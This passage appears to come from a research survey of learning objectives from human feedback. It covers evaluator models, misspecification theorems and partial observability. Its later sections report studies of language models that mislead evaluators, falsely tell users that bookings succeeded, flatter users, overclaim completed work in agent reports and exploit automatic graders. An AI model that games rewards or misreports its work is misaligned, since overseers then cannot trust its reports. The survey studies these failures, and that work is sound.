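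With one demonstration and 200 simulated labels, this method outperformed the other five on six of eight robot-arm tasks, although those five had no demonstration to learn from. Gao and colleagues also collected 200 labels from people for each of two tasks. With these labels, the arm closed a box in 56% of attempts, compared with 19% for Preference Transformer, and swept an object into a hole in 70%, compared with 39%.

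Similarity to an expert is still a questionable stand-in for human attention. A serious mistake looks nothing like a good demonstration, so it gets almost no weight. Suppose two ordinary moments are at a distance of 0.2 from the demonstration and a crash is at 3. With τ = 0.7, the setting that worked best, the crash gets less than 1% of the weight. A person would probably base their whole judgement on the crash. Preference Transformer gave high weight to a comparable moment, when the robot flipped over.

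None of these papers compared the weights with a record of what people attended to. Verma and Metcalf leave this to future work and acknowledge that different people may find different moments important. Eye tracking would be a useful start, though people can look at something without noticing it. So far, the results show that unequal weights can improve training, but not that they match human attention. Even weights that matched attention perfectly would only help the learner assign credit among the moments people noticed.

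### Attributes missing from the objective

When evaluators never notice an attribute, their comparisons give the learner no reason to value it. The learned objective then omits the attribute, much as a fixed list can omit an event. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system optimises such an objective for a long time.

They give the example of a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts from the first row of this table:

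| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising an incomplete objective helps at first, then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, such as revenue, and score better.

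Partial attention makes the loss smaller. If evaluators give differences in diversity and well-being a tenth of their full weight, and the learner uses those weights, the true value ends at 15.5. At half weight it ends at 19.0, which is higher than at the start.

A minimum need not be disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem needs two further conditions to guarantee that the true value will eventually fall below any chosen level. First, for every level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

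Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much the second condition matters. In one example, value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if it started from x = y = 3, where the value is 6, but a gain if it started from x = y = 2, where the value is 4. If beauty could fall to −10, the same system would end with a total value of about −5.7.

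Neth also considers the first condition too strict, because it excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, which requires that some missing attribute is currently above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If both hold, optimisation eventually leaves things worse than they were. The recommendation example meets this condition, since no state with zero well-being is worth more than 17.3 and the start is worth 18. Neither version of the result specifies how long the decline takes.

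Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to stop the system from changing attributes that the objective leaves out. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, revenue and quality could each rise to about 3.7, and the true value would reach 19.5. The second is for people to keep updating the objective so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. Neth objects that both remedies require information about the attributes that were too hard to measure.

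He considers a less demanding rule, which is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall and then look for a better objective. People would have to notice that the service had deteriorated, but not that diversity had fallen. They couldn't detect the deterioration from the objective, which keeps rising from 10 to 14.1 while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

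## How wrong the model of the evaluator may be

Every approach so far relies on a model of the evaluator, and every such model is partly wrong. Better psychology will steadily produce better learners if small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes in the learned objective, but not if small mistakes can ruin the objective, because the model will never be perfect.

Most research on this question concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner watches a person act and infers their reward function. Answering a comparison is also an action, so much of this research applies to feedback too.

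### Opposite wants, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Lang and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem when explaining why a belief model needs outside information.

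For any reward function at all, some planner reproduces the behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. There is also a more troubling construction. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and consistently chooses actions that work against it. The sigmoid has the same symmetry, because β × (G(a) − G(b)) stays the same if β and all the values change sign. For example, a Robotaxi evaluator with β = 0.5 might value a pickup at 6, a roadblock at −1 and a crash at −5. An evaluator with β = −0.5 and values of −6, 1 and 5 would give the same answers with the same probabilities.

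More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how much a system can lose by not knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose a system must choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1. If it always picks the same one, it could lose 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

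Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour may not identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as that the person wants nothing and follows π by reflex. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, however, and program length also depends on the programming language.

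The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but modest assumptions can make much of it possible again. If we assume that β is positive, meaning that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, we can rule out the reversed Robotaxi evaluator. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*, because behaviour alone can't establish them. They argue that people must share some, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong.

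Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The call is the same either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell the two cases apart, as long as they knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for.

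### When a tiny error is fatal

Even with reasonable assumptions, the learner's planner will differ somewhat from the real one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how this difference affects a learner that picks the reward parameter θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed and real choice probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

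Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred θ. For any dataset of continuous actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but for whom the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed values. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large if θ can be.

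A numerical version of their example shows how this happens. A person chooses a slider setting between 0 and 1. The model predicts that people with θ near 1 tend to choose high settings and people with θ near 0 tend to choose low ones. The learner sees a single setting of 0.9 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are actually a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is 10⁻¹³ wide, they choose a setting in it about once in 15,000 times, and the KL divergence is only about 0.001. A setting inside the interval is nevertheless overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

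The second theorem excludes such quirks. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to form a single hill that curves by at least some amount c everywhere. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again later. Under this condition, which Hong and colleagues call strong log-concavity,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

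Both theorems can be true because they treat the data differently. The pessimistic theorem takes a fixed dataset and constructs a person whose quirk occurs exactly at those data points. The optimistic theorem averages over the datasets that a given person would produce, and it requires that person's responses to vary smoothly with θ.

The smaller c is, the weaker the bound. Suppose a learner estimates the value of a Robotaxi pickup, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10, by asking people to compare a run with one pickup to an uneventful run. With β = 0.5, c is only 0.0017, because once a pickup is valuable enough that people almost always prefer it, raising its value further hardly changes their answers. If a pickup is worth 6 and the learner wrongly assumes β = 0.45, it will estimate 6.7 given enough answers, an error of 0.7. The KL divergence is 0.0022, and the theorem guarantees only that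 the typical error is below 1.6. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result on simulated people. In three small grid worlds, demonstrators chose between a distant goal and a nearer waypoint, and either underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In every case, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

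Ten real people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily as the share of the human policy in the mix rose.

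This test is encouraging but easy, because each new model moved directly towards the truth. Real improvements in psychology may correct one bias and leave another that used to offset it. The optimistic theorem, like the robustness theorem for belief matrices, assumes that the data leave no ambiguity about the objective.

### Which mistakes the standard models survive

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) applies a stricter test. It assumes unlimited data and asks when a learner with the wrong model still learns an objective exactly as good as the true one. This can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

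| What the learner assumes about the person | Best policies are still right if | Full ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | The assumption is exactly true | Never guaranteed |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | They sometimes take every action, and the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | No simple rule | Only the size of the bonus is wrong |

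A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the learned values. The Boltzmann model leads to the right behaviour even when people's mistakes follow a different pattern, as long as the best action remains the most likely.

Skalse and Abate also require the data to be possible under the learner's model. Xing's example doesn't meet this condition, because no single set of values can produce its three majorities. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the learner's wrong ranking, even though most people preferred the better answer in every pair. An evaluator with a partial view can break the other condition, that the better option is the more likely choice. In the CUDA example where p_hide is 0.5, the evaluator usually prefers a hidden failure to a logged one, although the hidden failure is worse.

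Assuming the wrong discount factor can make the inferred objective badly wrong under all three models. Suppose a person can have 3 now or 10 in two steps. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 8.1. A short-sighted person who acts as if the factor were 0.5 values waiting at 2.5, so they usually take the 3. A learner that assumes 0.9 infers that the later reward is worth less than 3.7. A system trained on this objective also takes the 3, which is worth 5.1 less than waiting. Skalse and Abate show that mistakes about where actions lead can cause equally serious errors.

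The test counts any change in the best policy as a failure, even one that loses little reward. If the person acts with a discount factor of 0.89 and the immediate reward is 8, the system loses only 0.1 by copying the person's choice. But small errors in the factor compound over long delays. A reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away is worth 3.7 with a factor of 0.99 and 1.3 with a factor of 0.98, so an error of 0.01 could lead a system to take an immediate reward of 1.4 instead.

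Hong and colleagues' bound for short-sighted people behaves in the same way. The divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the two discount factors, but the constant of proportionality grows rapidly as the factors approach 1. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 500, while a model that guesses at random among the five actions has a divergence of at most 1.6.

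Skalse and Abate suggested replacing the all-or-nothing test with a measure of distance between rewards. Later work includes *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The second paper covers wrong models and ambiguity together.

### Assuming the wrong bias

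Misunderstanding a person's biases can do more harm than the biases themselves. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people who planned too few steps ahead, overestimated their control over events, were too optimistic or had one of several other biases. A learner watched them act in 20 small random environments and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

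The learner's results varied somewhat from one bias to another when it was given the correct bias, but they were much worse when it treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, in a grid world with a small reward nearby and a large one further away, a person who plans too few steps ahead to reach the large reward goes to the small one. The learner assumes they considered both, and infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

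A bias that the learner understands can even be useful. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the reward, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and otherwise merged between two cars. The learner gained 0.70 units from this difference in behaviour.

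Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model was often good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The experiments used only simulated people, so they don't show whether researchers can identify the right type of bias in a real person.

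### Learning the bias from data

The learner could try to infer the planner from behaviour instead of choosing a bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, with a neural network that predicts what a person will do from a map and its rewards. The learner can keep the rewards fixed and train the network, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the predictions match the person's actions.

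The impossibility theorem means this needs extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but that doesn't rule out someone who gets everything backwards in every task. One version of their method therefore also uses tasks in which the researchers know the reward, much as Cui and colleagues did when they paid their viewers according to the bus's earnings. The other version assumes that people are close to optimal and starts by training the network to imitate an optimal planner.

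They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators in random mazes. The scores show how much of the maximum reward a system earned when it planned with the inferred rewards:

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, start near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
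| Boltzmann-rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Boltzmann-rational and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. But without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the average score of the last version fell from 86% to 3%. Its predictions of what demonstrators would do in new mazes still became more accurate, with accuracy rising from 64% to 72% for the optimal demonstrator. A model can therefore predict people's behaviour well while being almost completely wrong about what they want, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

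The network also planned only approximately, which lowered its score. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator was 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. Their full results are more favourable to learning, since the exact planner scored only 9% for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and 72% on average, well below both learned versions.

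Research on language models mostly makes smaller adjustments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes giving each evaluator their own β as a common way to model differences between people. Using the wrong β is harmless if everyone has the same one, but pooling people with different values of β distorts what the learner infers. Suppose half of the evaluators have β = 0.2 and half have β = 1. A learner that assumes one β for everybody will infer from their combined answers that a difference of 8 is only about 1.5 times as large as a difference of 4, rather than twice as large.

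Using a separate β for each person still means treating that person as equally reliable in every situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β to both the situation and the response. If β depended only on the situation, the learner would discount every answer in situations where a bias is likely, including answers from people who avoided it.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the more basic objection that evaluators' answers often don't express a genuine preference. In those cases, even a perfect model of human error would not help, because there is no preference to recover.

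### When the learner also sees only part

So far the learner has known exactly what happened, but in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Reza Zolnouri and Semih Cayci study a learner that sees only observations, such as a user's words, and never the true state. It uses an imperfect model of the environment to maintain a belief about the state. Each belief depends on the one before, so errors can build up. The learner then fits a reward to people's comparisons, averaging over its beliefs.

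The bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts:

error ≤ A/√N + B × ε/√ζ + C × √ζ

N is the number of comparisons, and ε is a bound on the average error in the learner's beliefs. A, B and C depend on quantities such as the length of the runs and the size of the rewards. The positive number ζ keeps the analysis stable when the comparisons barely test some aspects of the reward. Raising ζ reduces the middle term, which comes from the faulty model of the environment, but increases the last one, the regularisation bias. Zolnouri and Cayci make ζ roughly proportional to ε, so both terms shrink in proportion to √ε.

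More labels reduce only the sampling error, A/√N. Suppose a sensor on the bus detects that a door has opened. Given everything the bus has observed, the correct probability that a passenger got on is 75%, but the learner's model gives 50%. A pickup is worth 6, so the run is worth 4.5 on average, and in this theory people's answers reflect that value. The learner treats 4.5 as the value of half a pickup, so it concludes that a pickup is worth 9, however many labels it receives for runs like this.

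The other two terms can even grow slightly with N, because the bound on ε must hold for every run in the dataset. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many labels, while halving the other two terms takes beliefs that are about four times as accurate.

The constants limit the theorem's practical use. The constant A becomes very large when one run can be so much better than another that people's answers are almost certain. For runs of 20 steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, it includes a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The theorem also assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and reflect correct beliefs about the state. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the evaluator and the learner each see a different part of the behaviour and are both mistaken about the rest.

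To stop errors in the learner's beliefs from building up, Zolnouri and Cayci require the environment to *mix*, which means that the past must gradually stop mattering. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the possible next states from any two current states, given the same action. It is 1 if the current state has no influence on the next and 0 if two states can lead to entirely different places. Let κ_Φ be the corresponding overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is

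α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If this condition holds, the expected error in the beliefs is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that the faulty model can add in a single step. In the paper's example, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the bound is about eight times the single-step error.

When κ_P is at least 0.75, the condition always holds. When κ_P is 0.5, it holds only if κ_Φ is above two thirds, which means the observations must not distinguish the states very well. Clearer observations can do harm because a learner that interprets them with a faulty model can change its belief sharply in the wrong direction, and the condition has to allow for the worst case.

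Robotaxi doesn't meet the condition. Two buses that start on different squares and make the same move end up on different squares, so κ_P is 0 and α can't be below 1. The same is true of any hidden fact that lasts, such as whether CUDA is installed. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition is stricter than necessary and can be too conservative for nearly deterministic systems. Learning may still work in such systems, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

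## Evidence from language models trained on people's approval

The theorem on deceptive inflation describes a learner with unlimited feedback from an evaluator whose choices follow the sigmoid exactly. Developers train language models on limited feedback from real people and on scores from automatic graders, so only experiments can show whether the predicted failures also occur in these models.

Training can reward bad work for at least four reasons. The evaluator may be unable to see the fault, or may have all the information needed to find it but not the time or attention. The evaluator may also understand a flattering answer fully and still like it. Or an automatic grader may miss something that a person would have noticed. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a full record of the system's actions would expose a hidden failure, but it wouldn't stop people from preferring flattering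 answers.

### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge the work of language models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and were not told which answers came from the trained model.

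These evaluators gave no feedback during training. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and one to earlier human judgements of arguments about stories. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

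| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair. Carelessness doesn't explain the rise either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

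The evaluators had access to all the information they needed, since the answer key came from people who read the same stories without a time limit. But few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Limited time is a likely reason the evaluators approved wrong answers, though it doesn't explain why training made those answers more convincing.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never received the story, only the question, the two choices and the language model's argument. The language model saw about a tenth of a typical story during training, which GPT-4o, used as a check, judged too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. If the language model can't work out the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can only make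 the argument sound better.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they used the newer model with shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but they no longer saw it fall as the reward rose.

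Chandna and colleagues count only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, a stricter criterion than the original claim requires. If the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, people may still approve more wrong answers. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether this would have happened. On the programming task, they found that the training set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun the experiment.

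The original study remains good evidence that training against a grader that sees only part of the relevant text can produce answers that mislead people who see more of it. It is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally give the grader the missing text. A control also suggests that the grader was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

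### Hidden failures and welcome flattery

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their tasks allow a comparison between hidden failure and flattery. In a booking task, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In tasks about therapy and politics, the user could read the whole answer, and rated it highly if it supported what they already wanted to do or believed.

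Training produced bad behaviour in all three settings. The assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, encouraged harmful plans in therapy conversations and agreed with extreme opinions in political ones. The users' partial view explains only the false claims about bookings. Showing the therapy and politics users more would have changed nothing, because they had already seen everything relevant and approved of it.

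Even in the booking task, the simulated users' partial view was not the only problem, because they also tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted an error. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. Ratings given in hindsight can miss lost opportunities such as these bookings.

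The researchers then varied the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. An average over all users can therefore miss a failure that affects a few of them.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what a language model can learn from these ratings, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, which makes the 2% result the most important one.

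### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the training, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

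This can happen even if what users like doesn't change. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary reward counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.

A preference for flattery fits this case best, since users could read every word they were rating. They couldn't see the longer-term effects, however, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Retraining the model with and without the ratings, while keeping everything else the same, would have measured their effect.

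OpenAI released the model because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The trial users shared the preference that had helped cause the problem, so their approval was poor evidence that the model was free of it.

### Agents that report more than they did

People who delegate programming to an agent often read only its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

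They also studied 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, though it had often done real work too. In one case, an agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent the result to the wrong place. This collection includes only faults that users noticed, so unnoticed faults may follow a different pattern.

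A controlled test found even higher rates. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how they had done it. The agents missed at least one file entirely in 68% of 1,140 reviews, even though the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap.

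The false claims also hid defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew that more checking was needed. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates may not be typical.

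These failures look like deceptive inflation, but the study did not test what caused them. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries during training. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agents always did the work they reported. In that case, even a grader who saw the full record would have found no false claims to penalise, and the habit of reporting success would become harmful only on longer tasks.

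According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible does not seem to be enough to make a model admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

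Developers' own tests show improvement. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its programming work 4.6% of the time, versus 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of 100 runs of the file reviews, so a low rate on one test may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, found that the model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models, but was less honest under pressure than recent ones.

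OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,000 internal programming tasks. The flags cover other misbehaviour as well as false reports. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by the news site Transformer, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate to almost zero between the two models. Training could remove the behaviours that developers test for and leave related ones in place.

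### Honest mistakes and habits

An agent can also report success because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlling a robot had to judge their own success from images, contact and the robot's state. Three of them wrongly claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. None could see the automatic checker's result, so some of these claims were probably honest mistakes.

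*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, compared builders' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This pattern suggests that the errors weren't just random confusion, since that should sometimes make an agent report failure after succeeding. But honest mistakes could also lean towards overstatement, because an agent that wrongly thinks its work is unfinished can keep working, whereas one that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop and report success.

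*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some agents reported success without having made any progress. It concludes that their behaviour can't show whether they misjudged the situation or reported success as their default way to stop. Researchers could test this by giving the agents the checker's verdict in half of the runs, which should eliminate honest mistakes but not a habit of reporting success. The file reviews come close to this design because the record of which files an agent had opened was already in its context, though an agent might overlook part of a long record.

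Researchers would have to vary the training itself to find out what it contributes. They could train copies of one model on the same long tasks, using three groups of evaluators. The first group would see only the final report, the second would also see the full record, and the third would get the record and plenty of time to read it. If the record alone reduces false claims, evaluators who saw only the report were missing hidden failures. If the record helps only when evaluators have extra time, the problem was their limited attention. Researchers could also measure evaluators' preference for flattery by asking them to compare reports that state the same facts in different tones. None of the studies above includes all of these comparisons.

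### Failures without a misled person

Sceptics can object that much of the training signal no longer comes from people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives: judgements by other AI models, and automatic checks such as unit tests or comparison with a known answer. These can fail for reasons unrelated to what a person saw or believed.

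*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) supports this objection. It measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as skipping required steps or exploiting weaknesses in the automatic scoring. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's further training relied on reinforcement learning. Their further training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Making the test environment more secure, which required no model of anyone's beliefs, cut the rate of shortcuts by 88% across the benchmark without reducing task success.

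Grading by final answer alone creates a similar problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined the full solutions that leading models gave to hard science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, between 8% and 44% of the answers that earned credit came from guessing, searching or another shortcut instead of a valid derivation. The models often wrote out the shortcut openly, but the grader looked only at the answer. This is a failure if the evaluator is testing scientific reasoning, but it may not matter to someone who needs only the answer.

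These results are evidence against blaming every failure on a misled person, but partial observation can still matter, because an automatic grader that reads only the final answer also has a partial view. The identity behind the theorem on deceptive inflation applies to this grader too, since overestimates raise the score it gives in the same way. However, developers can inspect and repair an automatic check much more easily than a person's beliefs.

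People are still part of the process. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between responses, and many tasks have no answer that a program can check. Using an AI model as the judge can cause the same problem. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a judge rose, but its accuracy did not.

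The researchers also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same underlying model found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for such claims. A detector like this could give graders information about the agent's behaviour that the final report leaves out. But if developers used it as a training reward, they would be training agents with a grader that still misses about one in eight of these claims.
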